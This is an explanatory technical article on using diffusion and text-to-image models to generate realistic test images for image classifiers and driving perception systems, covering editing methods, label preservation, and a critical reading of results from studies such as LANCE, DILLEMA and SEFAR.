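# Diffusion and Text-to-Image Models as Generators of Realistic Test Images

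## How diffusion models produce test images, and what a valid test needs

Engineers use generated test images to search for errors in a vision system, called the system under test. A generative model, the generator, makes these images from a text description or by altering a photograph. The system under test may be an image classifier, which assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, or the part of a driving system that finds lanes, vehicles and people in camera frames. Since about 2023, testers have turned to diffusion models as generators. A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise, then makes an image by removing noise step by step.

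The usual way to test a classifier is to count its errors on labelled photographs held back from training. This set is finite and usually comes from the same collecting effort as the training data, so it tends to have the same gaps. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, give as a reason for generating tests that the available photographs may not cover what the classifier meets after deployment. Rare conditions are the least well covered. If one frame in ten thousand shows a snowy street at night, a test set of 50,000 frames contains about five of them, too few to estimate an error rate. Collecting more frames would supply enough snowy ones, but they would also differ from the sunny ones in street, traffic and hour, so the effect of the snow would be hard to isolate. Nobody can retake a photograph with the same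 cars in the same places and only the weather changed. A paired edit is an attempt to approximate this with a test image made from a known original, so that the system's outputs on the two images can be compared.

Older methods of generating test images have limits. Small pixel perturbations usually leave the correct answer unchanged, but the resulting images stay close to the original photograph. Driving simulators can change the weather, but only to conditions their developers built in. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* that each new condition requires domain knowledge and development work inside the game engine. Earlier generators were variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs). Variational autoencoders compress images into short codes, then decode altered codes to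 make new images. In a GAN, one network learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Maryam and colleagues found autoencoders good enough for handwritten digits, while a diffusion model produced more usable failures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### From noise to image

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the basic procedure. Training takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random Gaussian noise $e$:

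$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;e$$

The step number $t$ runs from 1 to $T$, and $a_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ increases. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$. On their schedule, the image's weight $\sqrt{a_t}$ is about 0.28 halfway through, while the noise's weight is about 0.96. By the end, the image's weight is less than 0.01, so almost nothing of the image remains.

A neural network, the denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, takes the noisy picture $x_t$ and the step number $t$ and estimates the noise $e$ that was added. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error $\|e - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$ over many images, steps and draws of noise. The mixing formula gives $x_t$ directly for any $t$, so training doesn't have to add the noise one step at a time.

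Generation does have to walk through it. The sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$ and repeats, for $t = T, \dots, 1$,

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-b_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{b_t}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $b_t$ is the amount of noise that step $t$ added in the forward direction, $a_t$ is the product of all the factors $1-b$ up to $t$, and $z$ is fresh noise of size $\sigma_t$, which the last step leaves out. Broadly, the early steps settle the picture's layout and the late ones its texture. The training objective rewards pictures that are probable given the training images. It doesn't refer to whether a traffic light is red or a figure is a person, so a tester who needs such details to be right has to impose those requirements separately.

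Running diffusion directly on pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) report in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that training the strongest pixel-based models takes 150 to 1,000 GPU days, and that generating 50,000 samples takes about five days on one GPU. To reduce this, they first train an autoencoder, whose encoder turns an image into a smaller grid of numbers called the latent. Diffusion runs on the latent, and the decoder then turns the finished latent into an image in one pass. Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model of this design, represents a 512 × 512 pixel image as a 64 × 64 latent grid.

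Rombach and colleagues chose mild compression so as to discard only detail that people do not perceive. This is a weaker assurance for test images, because the system under test may well react to such detail. Small objects also occupy few cells of the latent grid. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall covers about two and a half by six cells.

Text enters through a mechanism called cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or word fragment. At every location in the picture, the denoiser compares its own features (the queries $Q$) with a key for each word ($K$), and uses the match to weight the words' contents ($V$):

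$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. A patch of the picture whose weight falls mostly on "bus" takes its content from "bus". The training loss stays as before, with the prompt as an extra input to the denoiser.

### The guidance scale

A prompt fed in this way has only a loose hold on the picture. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a cheap way to tighten it. During training they blank out the condition at random (10 or 20 per cent of the time worked best), so that one network learns to denoise both with a condition and without. At each step of generation the network then runs twice, and the sampler uses

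$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

where $c$ is the prompt or class label. The difference between the two predictions is what the prompt contributes, and $w$ exaggerates it. Setting $w = 0$ gives the plain conditional model. Other work writes the same rule with a guidance scale $s = 1 + w$, as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t) + s\,(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t))$, so a guidance scale of 7.5 in one paper is $w = 6.5$ in another. The method displaced an earlier one that steered sampling with the gradient of a separate classifier, and *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) treats it as the standard control for conditional diffusion.

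The effect of the guidance weight $w$ is clearest in Ho and Salimans's runs on small ImageNet images, with 50,000 samples per setting. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. It was best, at 1.55, with weak guidance ($w = 0.1$) and rose to 26.22 at $w = 4$. The Inception score, which rewards images that a classifier confidently assigns to one class, improved from 53.7 without guidance to 260.2 at $w = 4$. Strong guidance also saturated the colours.

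Raising the scale makes the pictures match the prompt more closely but also makes them more alike. At a low scale, some pictures lack the thing the prompt asked for. Maryam and colleagues add that high values sometimes lower image quality. They chose 3.5 for a starting image and 1.4 while their search altered it.

Guidance favours pictures whose class is obvious, so a heavily guided test set probably omits the hard cases it was made to include. Ho and Salimans warn about lost variety where part of the data is already underrepresented, such as rare weather. On the other hand, garish colours may cause a classifier to fail for reasons unrelated to the prompt. The two effects push the error rate in opposite directions, and I see no general argument for which is larger.

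An error rate measured on generated images depends on the guidance scale as well as the classifier, so a study that doesn't report the scale is hard to interpret.

### Ways of controlling the result

The simplest method is to use only a text prompt, such as "a city street at night, photograph". This produces any number of night streets, but not pairs of images that differ only in lighting. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) observes that the same prompt gives drastically different pictures with two random seeds. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) note in *InstructPix2Pix* that small changes of wording can have a similar effect, as "a picture of a cat" and "a picture of a black cat" can produce wildly different cats. Comparing generated day streets with generated night streets therefore mixes the effect of lighting with that of every other difference between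 the images.

Partial noising starts from an existing image. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) adds noise up to a time $t_0$ between 0 and 1 and denoises from there. With a text-to-image model, the denoising follows a new prompt. More noise makes the result more realistic but less faithful to the input, and at $t_0 = 1$ nothing of the input remains. Values of $t_0$ from 0.3 to 0.6 worked well when the input was a painting in coarse coloured strokes. Turning day into night is probably hard with this method, because overall brightness survives a lot of noise, and the amount needed to change it also wipes out small objects.

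Inversion avoids the random noise. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) introduced samplers that can be fully deterministic, so that a given starting noise always leads to the same image. Running such a sampler backwards finds a starting noise for a real photograph, and running it forwards again with an edited prompt produces the edit. To keep the layout, the Prompt-to-Prompt method copies the cross-attention maps of the original run into the edited one. But each backward step is an approximation, and guidance amplifies the accumulated error until the sampler can't reproduce the photograph accurately even without an edit. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the usual remedy, null-text inversion, which inverts the photograph at a guidance scale of 1 and then, at a scale of 7.5, tunes the empty prompt's vector at every step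 until the forward run retraces the backward one. *DirectEdit* (2026), a method for the newer flow-based generators, avoids this slow tuning and reports better fidelity in both reconstruction and editing.

Instruction editing replaces the description of the finished picture with a command such as "make it night". Brooks and colleagues trained InstructPix2Pix for this on about 454,000 synthetic examples. A language model, tuned on 700 human-written cases, wrote the instructions and captions, and Stable Diffusion with Prompt-to-Prompt generated the before and after pictures. The editor has two guidance scales, one for the input image and one for the instruction. In the driving frames of Baresi and colleagues, too much weight on the instruction damaged the road, and too much on the image left the edit incomplete. Because the training pictures came from Stable Diffusion, the editor may also have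 learned to associate "night" with whatever else that model tended to change along with the light.

Inpainting regenerates only a masked part of an image and keeps the rest. At every denoising step, *RePaint* (Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) takes the kept pixels from the original, with noise added to match that step, and the others from the model. Without further adjustment, this produces fills that match the surrounding texture but make no sense, such as fur filling a gap beside a dog's head. *RePaint* therefore steps back and forth between noise levels so that the two regions can adjust to each other, with little further benefit after about ten repeats. Baresi and colleagues choose the mask by what the image shows, keeping the road and repainting everything around it. If the inpainting happens in latent space, the decoder also re-renders the kept region, so its pixels may change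 unless the tester pastes the original ones back.

Text prompts are poor at specifying layout. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduces ControlNet, which takes the layout from an image supplied with the prompt, such as an edge map, a depth map, or a segmentation map that labels each pixel as road, sky or car. The method freezes Stable Diffusion, makes a trainable copy of its encoding layers to process the map, and connects the two through layers whose weights start at zero. The combined model therefore behaves exactly like the original at the first training step, and the map's influence grows as training continues. The map constrains shapes but not their content, so an outline of a person can come out as a person, a statue or a gap between two parked vans.

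Testers also combine these methods. One strategy from Baresi and colleagues inpaints the surroundings of a road, then adds partial noise to the whole frame and denoises it, using the original image's edge map as a control. This removes the seam between old and new content, but it can also alter the road, and stronger denoising preserves the road less well.

### What counts as the correct answer

None of these methods supplies the correct answer for the picture it generates. In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines the correct output for a test input, and the oracle problem is the lack of a dependable one. A held-out photograph has a label assigned by a person, whereas a generated picture takes its label from its prompt or its original image, on the assumption that the generator produced what was intended. Maryam and colleagues write that existing test generators often don't check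 this assumption.

A test image is valid if it belongs to the domain the system was built for and people can recognise what it shows. It preserves its label if the correct answer is still the one the tester expects. Maryam and colleagues illustrate both properties with three images that a handwritten-digit classifier got wrong. People read the first as the expected 9, the second shows a different digit, and the third shows no digit at all. Only the first counts against the classifier, because it is valid and preserves its label.

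The third, realism, is how much the image looks like a photograph. Meng and colleagues distinguish it from faithfulness, the similarity between output and input, and note that either can occur without the other. An unrelated photograph is realistic but unfaithful, while returning a crude painting unchanged gives a faithful output that doesn't look like a photograph. Faithfulness is also no substitute for label preservation. The 20 × 50 pixel pedestrian covers 0.4 per cent of a 512 × 512 frame, so removing her could have hardly any effect on a pixel-by-pixel distance, whereas changing day to night alters almost every pixel but leaves her in place.

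Suppose a daytime photograph from a car's colour camera shows a woman stepping off the kerb, and a tester uses a generator to change the scene to night. The system under test is a pedestrian detector, and its expected output is one pedestrian at the kerb.

The result might be a flat blue picture with smeared street lamps. Nobody would take it for a photograph, but it is recognisably a street at night and the woman is plainly there. The image is valid and its label is correct, though it isn't realistic.

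The generator may also produce a convincing night scene but turn the woman into a litter bin in the shadow of a van. The image is realistic and valid, but its correct label has changed, so a detector that reports no pedestrian is right.

The generator might instead have rendered "night" as a green night-vision image. Such photographs exist, and the woman would be clearly visible, so the image would be realistic and correctly labelled. But a colour camera on a car never produces such an image, so it would not be a valid test of this detector.

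Finally, the oracle can fail even when the picture is good in all three respects. The tester may use a judge, which is a model that serves as the oracle or validity check. The judge is often a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. If it misclassifies the woman as a cyclist, it marks the detector's correct output as an error.

### Four explanations of a candidate failure

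In this kind of test, the tester chooses an intended change, the generator produces an image, a check accepts or rejects it, and the system under test processes the accepted images. For Baresi and colleagues, the intended change is a new condition from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of road, weather, light and place in which a driving system is supposed to work. Their check uses a segmentation model to find the road in the original and edited frames, and discards the edit if the two road shapes differ too much. A stricter threshold lets fewer altered roads through but discards more good images. The check matters because the share of valid images ranged from 52 to 99 per cent in their experiments.

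When the output differs from the expected one, the tester has a candidate failure with four possible explanations, more than one of which can apply to the same image. The detector may have a real weakness in finding people in the dark, in which case it would also miss this woman in a real photograph taken that night. The cause may be a generation artefact, an unintended trace or distortion such as a halo where the mask ended or a fine pattern from the decoder. The correct label may have changed, as with the litter bin. Or the judge may be wrong and the detector right.

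The same faults can also hide a weakness in the detector. If the image scale is so high that the street barely darkens, the detector finds the woman, but this pass is not evidence that it can find her at night. Testers who inspect only the failures will miss this problem.

A candidate failure becomes a confirmed failure once someone has found that its image is valid and preserves the label. Careful human inspection can establish this, and it handles changed labels and mistaken judges fairly well. Artefacts are harder to catch, because an image can look valid to everyone who inspects it and still contain a pattern that only the system under test responds to. The generator may therefore still be the cause of a confirmed failure.

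## Experiments that edit a photograph and compare the result with the original

With paired edits, the measured effect of a change is the difference between the system's outputs on the original photograph and on the edited version. Because each photograph is compared with its own edited version, the subject, its pose, the camera angle and anything else that made the original easy or hard should be the same in both.

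For a classifier, only the photographs on which the answer flips between right and wrong affect the result. If $b$ of $n$ photographs go from right to wrong after the edit and $c$ go from wrong to right, accuracy changes by $(c-b)/n$, with a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a classifier labels 180 of 200 photographs correctly, and 170 of the edited versions. After editing, it gets 12 wrong that it had right before, and 2 right that it had wrong. Its accuracy drops by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8 points when each edited version is compared with its original. With two unrelated sets of 200 photographs, the same drop would have a standard error of 3.3 points and could easily be due to chance.

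### Changing one element of a caption

In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) automated the whole procedure, including the choice of edits. They started with 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 15 classes that classifiers tend to recognise by their surroundings.

First, the captioning model BLIP-2 describes the photograph in at least 20 words. LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on about 600 example edits from GPT-3.5, then rewrites one element of the caption: the subject, the object, the background, an adjective or the domain (for instance, changing "a photo of" to "a painting of"). A text filter discards rewrites that barely differ from the original wording, as well as those whose new words are close in meaning to the class label, because they might change the correct answer.

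Next, LANCE regenerates the photograph with the new caption, using Stable Diffusion with null-text inversion and Prompt-to-Prompt. A new background needs more freedom than a new adjective, so LANCE tries reusing one set of the original's attention maps for between 40 and 90 per cent of the denoising steps. It checks the results with CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space. If $\Delta I$ is the difference between the vectors of the two images and $\Delta T$ the difference between those of the two captions, the check relies on

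$$\cos(\Delta I, \Delta T) = \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{|\Delta I|\,|\Delta T|}$$

One filter uses a score that is high when the picture has changed in the same direction as the caption. The new picture must also match the new caption better than the old one. None of these filters uses the tested classifier's answer, so the 781 surviving edits were not selected for causing failures.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each of the four classifiers that Prabhu and colleagues tested. The middle column gives the results when a simpler program replaced a random word of the caption.

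| Classifier | Original photographs | Random word replaced | LANCE edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
| ConvNext | 85.4 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 50.1 | 48.3 |

Regenerating the photographs without any edit changed these accuracies by at most 0.4 points, so the drops of 4 to 8 points don't come from inversion and decoding alone.

These drops are differences between the average accuracies on two sets, not between matched pairs. Some classes yielded more usable edits than others (swimming caps more than hockey pucks, for example), so the two sets may differ in their mix of easy and hard photographs. The base set has 750 photographs, but all the accuracies on originals are multiples of 1/576, which suggests that only 576 were used in the comparison. Treating the two sets as independent samples gives a standard error of about 2 points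 on each drop. Matching each edit with its original would probably reduce that error.

Prabhu and colleagues use matched pairs for a second measure, the absolute change in the classifier's confidence in the correct class. Background edits had the largest effect on it, followed by domain edits. Because the measure is absolute, it counts increases and decreases in confidence equally.

In the human check, 15 people rated 50 edited images, ten for each type of edit. On scales from 1 to 5, the images averaged 4.2 for realism, 3.7 for carrying out the edit, and 4.5 for changing nothing irrelevant. Background edits, which had the largest measured effect, scored lowest for carrying out the edit, at 3.3, because the generator sometimes altered the wrong region.

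The raters considered the original label still plausible for 95 per cent of the images, but the remaining 5 per cent is about the size of the effect. If ResNet-50 was marked wrong on every image with a changed label, its accuracy on the others was 74.0/0.95, or 77.9 per cent, and its drop shrinks from 5.8 points to 2.0. ConvNext's drop disappears, while CLIP's remains above 5 points. This is the worst case, and 50 images give only a rough estimate of the share of changed labels. Still, it is hard to agree with Prabhu and colleagues that such errors are too rare to matter much.

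Edits that repeatedly cause the same error are more convincing than the averages. ResNet-50's confidence in "dog sled" fell when edits replaced the huskies with another breed, even one that commonly pulls sleds. Changing photographs to paintings lowered its accuracy in 14 of the 15 classes, though this is a weakness only if the classifier is meant to handle paintings.

### Keeping only the outlines

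*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also edits images through their captions, but keeps much less of the original. BLIP-2 writes the caption. A language model, LLaMA-2 13B, uses the caption and a description of the task to list the words that can change without affecting the correct answer. For a road scene, these might include the weather and the colour of a car, but not the car itself. The language model then proposes alternatives for these words and writes a new caption, adjusting the rest of the sentence to avoid inconsistencies such as a snow-covered desert. Finally, ControlNet generates an image from the new caption and the edge map of the original.

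The last step uses only the edge map from the original photograph, so when "grey car" becomes "red car" in the prompt, the generator also redraws the road surface, the sky and the light. The two images therefore share layout and pose but little else, and a tester can't attribute a failure to the car's new colour.

Baresi and colleagues generated 125,000 images from ImageNet, five from each of 25 originals in every class. ResNet-18 misclassified 53.3 per cent of the generated images and 5.3 per cent of the original test images. The corresponding rates were 45.5 and 2.6 per cent for ResNet-50, and 42.3 and 1.5 per cent for ResNet-152. The low error rates on the original images need checking before anyone relies on the comparison, because the team later reports that retraining improved ResNet-18 by 20 per cent on the original test set, which can't be a gain in accuracy if the network already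 classified 94.7 per cent of it correctly.

The results for the five versions of an original are also far from independent. Every version caused an error for 33 per cent of the originals, and none did for 25 per cent. If each version independently caused an error about half the time, both figures would be about 3 per cent. Much of the outcome therefore depends on the original image, perhaps on how well its outlines identify the object.

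Five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged whether each sampled image was valid, and the team discarded questions on which fewer than four agreed. In a random sample of 300 classification images, 99.7 per cent kept their label. In a sample of 100 images that ResNet-18 had misclassified, the workers found 82.7 per cent valid.

These two results conflict. If 17.3 per cent of the failures are invalid and failures make up 53.3 per cent of the images, at least 9 per cent of all images are invalid. The sample of 300 should then have contained about 28 invalid images, but it contained one. The workers may have answered differently worded questions in the two samples. The relevant figure for interpreting failures is 82.7 per cent, the share of failures that are valid. Baresi and colleagues use it to reduce their average failure rate from 47.0 to 38.9 per cent.

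The driving test used frames from SHIFT, a simulated dataset, so its originals were not photographs. The system under test was DeepLabV3, a segmentation network that assigns a class to every pixel. People checked 100 edited frames for the three things most important to a driving system:

| Element | Questions | Discarded | Preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 100 | 7 | 98.9% |
| Vehicles | 25 | 1 | 100% |
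| Pedestrians | 15 | 2 | 84.6% |

The pedestrian figure is 11 out of 13, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 55 to 98 per cent. Counting the two discarded frames as losses would lower it to 73 per cent. The figure is still a reason for caution about the 34-point rise in DeepLabV3's errors on pedestrians in the edited frames, because the editing may have removed some of those pedestrians.

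Accuracy fell most on pavements, from 97 to 38 per cent, compared with 99 to 90 per cent on roads and 97 to 87 per cent on vehicles. The human study didn't include pavements. It also didn't test whether objects had kept their exact shape, although the network's score depends on matching the original label at every pixel. DeepLabV3 had trained on simulator frames, so the edits changed the style of rendering as well as the weather.

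### Searching for the change that causes the failure

In LANCE and DILLEMA, a language model chooses the edits. In *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026), the user supplies trees of concepts, and the method searches them for concepts that cause failures. The user starts from a requirement, such as "if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, do not accelerate", and lists features that should make no difference to it. For example, "vehicle in front" branches into type and colour, and colour into black, green and blue, with room for concepts the user didn't think of.

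In each round, the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit changes one concept in images on which the system met the requirement. When the system fails on an edited image, a VLM compares it with the original and describes the differences. The program groups similar descriptions, and the most common ones become the concepts to edit in the next round. Edits to the vehicle's colour led to green, blue and teal, although the user had not listed teal.

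The later rounds are necessary because a difference found in many failures may be common across all the edits. If an editor often paints cars blue, blue will appear in many failures even if it has no effect. Changing only a car's colour to blue directly tests whether blue contributes to the failures.

Mozumder and colleagues used 100 starting images for each requirement and edited each one ten times per concept. When a vehicle was close ahead, changing its colour to green made the driving model accelerate in 39.7 per cent of the tests, compared with 11.3 per cent when it was changed to blue and 10.5 per cent when it was changed to a truck. Models fine-tuned for each requirement generated the starting images for these tests and for those on a NASA rover. Only the Mars tests edited camera images. In those tests, dust storms caused failures in 2.4 per cent of cases, while strong winds and sun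 glare caused none.

An edited image is a fair test only if the situation in the requirement still holds, for example if there is still a vehicle close ahead. Automatic checks found that it did in 93.4 per cent of images overall and in 91.3 per cent of the driving images. The classifiers that checked the driving images had an average accuracy of 94.5 per cent, so their mistakes could explain most of the shortfall. The lowest pass rate was 71.4 per cent, for edits to the density of trees. Mozumder and colleagues inspected samples by eye and concluded that the images were fine and the check was too strict.

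### Two changes at once

Editing one concept at a time can't show whether two changes interact. Another requirement in the same study is that a car in the leftmost lane, outside an intersection, must not steer left. The failure rates for two background changes, separately and together, were:

| | Lighting unchanged | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-light pole unchanged | 0% | 29.1% |
| Traffic-light pole changed | 26.7% | 51.3% |

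The zero is there by selection, because the study started only from images that the system handled correctly.

Changing the lighting adds 29.1 points when the pole stays the same and 24.6 points (51.3 − 26.7) when it changes, for an average, or main effect, of 26.9 points. Changing the pole adds 26.7 points when the lighting stays the same and 22.2 when it changes, for a main effect of 24.5. The interaction is small (24.6 − 29.1 = −4.5 points), so the two effects are roughly additive, although Mozumder and colleagues write that combined changes amplify the model's vulnerability.

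Analysis of variance compares such effects with the ordinary variation between images. For each effect it calculates

$$F = \frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance within groups}}$$

If each cell has 100 independent images, $F$ is about 44 for lighting, 36 for the pole and 0.3 for their interaction. Without a real effect, $F$ would exceed 3.9 only about one time in twenty.

Edits to the vehicle ahead gave a different result. Changing it to a green truck caused failures in 25.5 per cent of tests, fewer than changing only its colour to green. Green added 39.7 percentage points to the failure rate when the vehicle type stayed the same but only 15.0 when the vehicle became a truck, a difference that an average effect for green would hide.

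Each two-level factor doubles the number of combinations, so five factors need 32. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes a fractional factorial plan, which tests a chosen subset, in this case eight. With fewer tests, an interaction between two factors can be mistaken for the effect of a third. Suppose a tester adds a wet road as a third factor to the green truck example and can test only four of the eight combinations. A standard plan makes the road wet for the unchanged vehicle and the green truck, and dry for the vehicles changed only in colour or only in type. Even if wetness has no effect, the wet cells average 12.8 per cent failures and the dry ones 25.1. The tester would conclude that a wet road prevents failures, when the difference comes from the interaction of colour and type.

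Sarkar's eight-image plan has the same problem. It sets the fourth factor from the first two and the fifth from the first and third. The paper labels the plan "resolution IV", which means that single effects are kept separate from interactions between pairs of factors, but with five factors this takes at least 16 images. The experiments used balanced sets of 5,000 and 400 images, so they support the analysis but not the claim that it can be done with fewer images.

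All the images in these experiments came from simple drawing programs, not from diffusion models or photographs. Sarkar trained a shape classifier on data with two deliberate faults: horizontal position revealed the shape, and only 5 of 40 orientations appeared. The analysis detected both, with $F = 45.9$ for orientation and 2.1 for position. It also gave a significant $F = 5.8$ for size, although Sarkar had not planted a fault there, so identifying the problem behind a significant result requires further checking.

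The last experiment used a faulty generator in which changing an object's drawing style also changed its size. The $F$ value for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, and the value for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6, so part of the effect of size appeared as an effect of style. Sarkar could detect this by comparing the faulty generator with a version that lacked the fault, but no such version exists for a diffusion editor.

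### Changes that come with the edit

Diffusion editors can change other parts of a photograph along with the attribute being edited. When LANCE made a woman middle-aged in a photograph labelled "miniskirt", the generator also changed her clothes. If the classifier then fails, the cause may be her clothes rather than her age. Comparing the edited photograph with the original can't show which change was responsible, because both her age and her clothes differ.

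Li and Chu (2026), in *Edit Spillover as a Probe*, had five image-editing models replace marked text in 200 images, then counted the pixels outside the marked box that had changed noticeably. The share ranged from 3.5 per cent for Qwen-2511 to 11.5 per cent for Nano Banana. Some of these changes were related to the meaning of the edit. For example, a model told to rename a noodle shop on its sign also changed the name on a menu elsewhere in the picture. The figures may not apply to edits of weather or materials, but they show that models can change things the instruction didn't mention.

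An edit that changes linked features together can also hide a classifier's failure. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in chest X-rays of pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, so a classifier may learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. A good test removes the disease and leaves the drain. But the generator has learned the same association, and when prompted to remove the disease it may remove the drain too. The classifier then correctly labels the image as disease-free, and the tester doesn't discover that it relies on the drain.

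Pérez-García and colleagues use two masks, one for the area that must change and one for the area that must not. The rest of the image can adjust slightly, which avoids visible seams. When they protected the chest drain and removed the disease, the classifier still reported disease. The method only works if the tester knows in advance what to protect and the two areas hardly overlap. They also found that LANCE, which uses no masks, moved the borders of the lungs, so the original outlines no longer fitted the edited X-rays.

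Testers can also check the edit afterwards. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic check that marks the region of the intended change and accepts the image only if enough has changed inside that region and little has changed outside it. This check would probably have caught the altered menu. It does not work for adding snow or nightfall, where almost every pixel should change, so the tester has to list what must stay the same and check each item separately.

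## Test sets generated from text descriptions

A tester who generates images from text alone can test scenes that nobody has photographed. However, the images don't come in matched pairs, so the tester has to compare error rates across two sets of images, which may differ in ways the prompts don't mention.

### Using failures to write new prompts

In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) described an early method of this kind. They mainly tested a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet, using images generated by the diffusion model Imagen.

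The search starts from a class label $y$. Imagen generates many images from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and the share that the classifier gets wrong is the baseline. Flamingo, a vision-language model, then captions the misclassified images in short sentences about the subject and its background. Imagen generates new images from each caption $z$, and the caption describes a failure if

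$$P(f(x)\neq y \mid z, y) > P(f(x)\neq y \mid y)$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer. In other words, images that fit the caption must cause more errors than images of the class in general. Finally, the program looks for a shorter caption with a similar effect, by trying each sentence alone and then dropping adjectives. Wiles and colleagues suggest that a language model could take over this rewriting.

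An answer counts as wrong only if the classifier's top three guesses include neither the right class nor a class close to it in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. The table shows how often the classifier made one particular mistake with and without the sentence the search found.

| Class | Sentence added to the prompt | Mistaken for | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | it is on a flower | bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
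| Crayfish | it is in a net | chain-link fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% |
| Persian cat | the background is green | snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |

The crayfish error became 3,721 times as frequent, but the ratio is that large mostly because the error was so rare to begin with. For each prompt, Wiles and colleagues generated images until 20 showed the error in question, which took 9.1 million images for the plain cat prompt.

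On real ImageNet photographs, the same classifier failed on 16 per cent of Persian cats, 8 per cent of flies and 18 per cent of crayfish. On images generated from the plain prompts, it failed on 0.11, 0.48 and 0.93 per cent. Wiles and colleagues suspect that Imagen generates more typical examples than those found in photographs. Failure rates on generated images therefore cannot be used to estimate failure rates on photographs, and only the comparison between prompts is informative.

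Even that comparison depends on Imagen drawing what was requested. In a check of 2,000 images, 3.95 per cent did not show the requested class, and 1.45 per cent showed something from a different WordNet family. The second figure is twice the share of flies that the classifier labelled as bees. Imagen may well have learned that insects on flowers are usually bees, and if it sometimes drew a bee instead of a fly, the classifier was right to label those images as bees.

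The automatic search also misses failures. It settled on Persian cats against a green background, but the classifier mistook Persian cats walking in snow for snow leopards five times as often. Generators can also misrepresent how common a feature is. Imagen drew 9 of 100 crayfish blue, whereas about one in 10,000 real crayfish is blue.

### How often the failures recurred

To test whether the failures were specific to Imagen, Wiles and colleagues generated 30 images per prompt with two other models. With DALL·E 2, the number of flies the classifier mistook for bees rose from zero in the plain images to nine when the flies were on flowers. The number of crayfish it mistook for a chain-link fence rose from zero to four when they were in nets. With Stable Diffusion, failures rose from four to 16 for crayfish but only from one to two for flies.

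They then collected 30 photographs per query from Google Image Search. Bee errors rose from zero to two when the flower was added, and fence errors rose from zero to four when the net was added. If the description made no difference, both bee errors would fall in the flower set about one time in four, and all four fence errors would fall in the net set about one time in 18. These results are in the expected direction but are weak evidence.

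A larger check tested 36 more failures on five separately trained ResNet-50s, with up to 100 photographs for each prompt. Six of the 36 recurred, each more often with the added description than without it. For example, the share of robins mistaken for hummingbirds rose from 1.1 to 10.3 per cent when the robins were flying. The other 30 never occurred with either prompt.

Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs for these 30 failures to show up. That is plausible for errors that affected one generated image in a thousand, but some were far more common. The classifier mistook 75 per cent of generated white envelopes with a red dot for ping-pong balls, and 42 per cent of generated fluffy white feather boas for Maltese dogs. A hundred matching photographs should have produced dozens of such errors. Of the 12 failures with a rate of at least 5 per cent on generated images,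 only four recurred on photographs. Either the search engine returned photographs that didn't fit the descriptions, or Imagen's envelopes and boas look more like ping-pong balls and Maltese dogs than real envelopes and boas do.

### Covering combinations of attributes

A search that starts from a plain prompt can only find failures in scenes the generator happens to produce. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) generated 40,000 images of cars from a plain prompt and used CLIP to sort them into 100 combinations of colour, background and type of car. An even spread would put 1 per cent of the images in each combination, but the rarest accounted for less than 0.01 per cent. When they named each combination in the prompts, every one accounted for more than 0.5 per cent.

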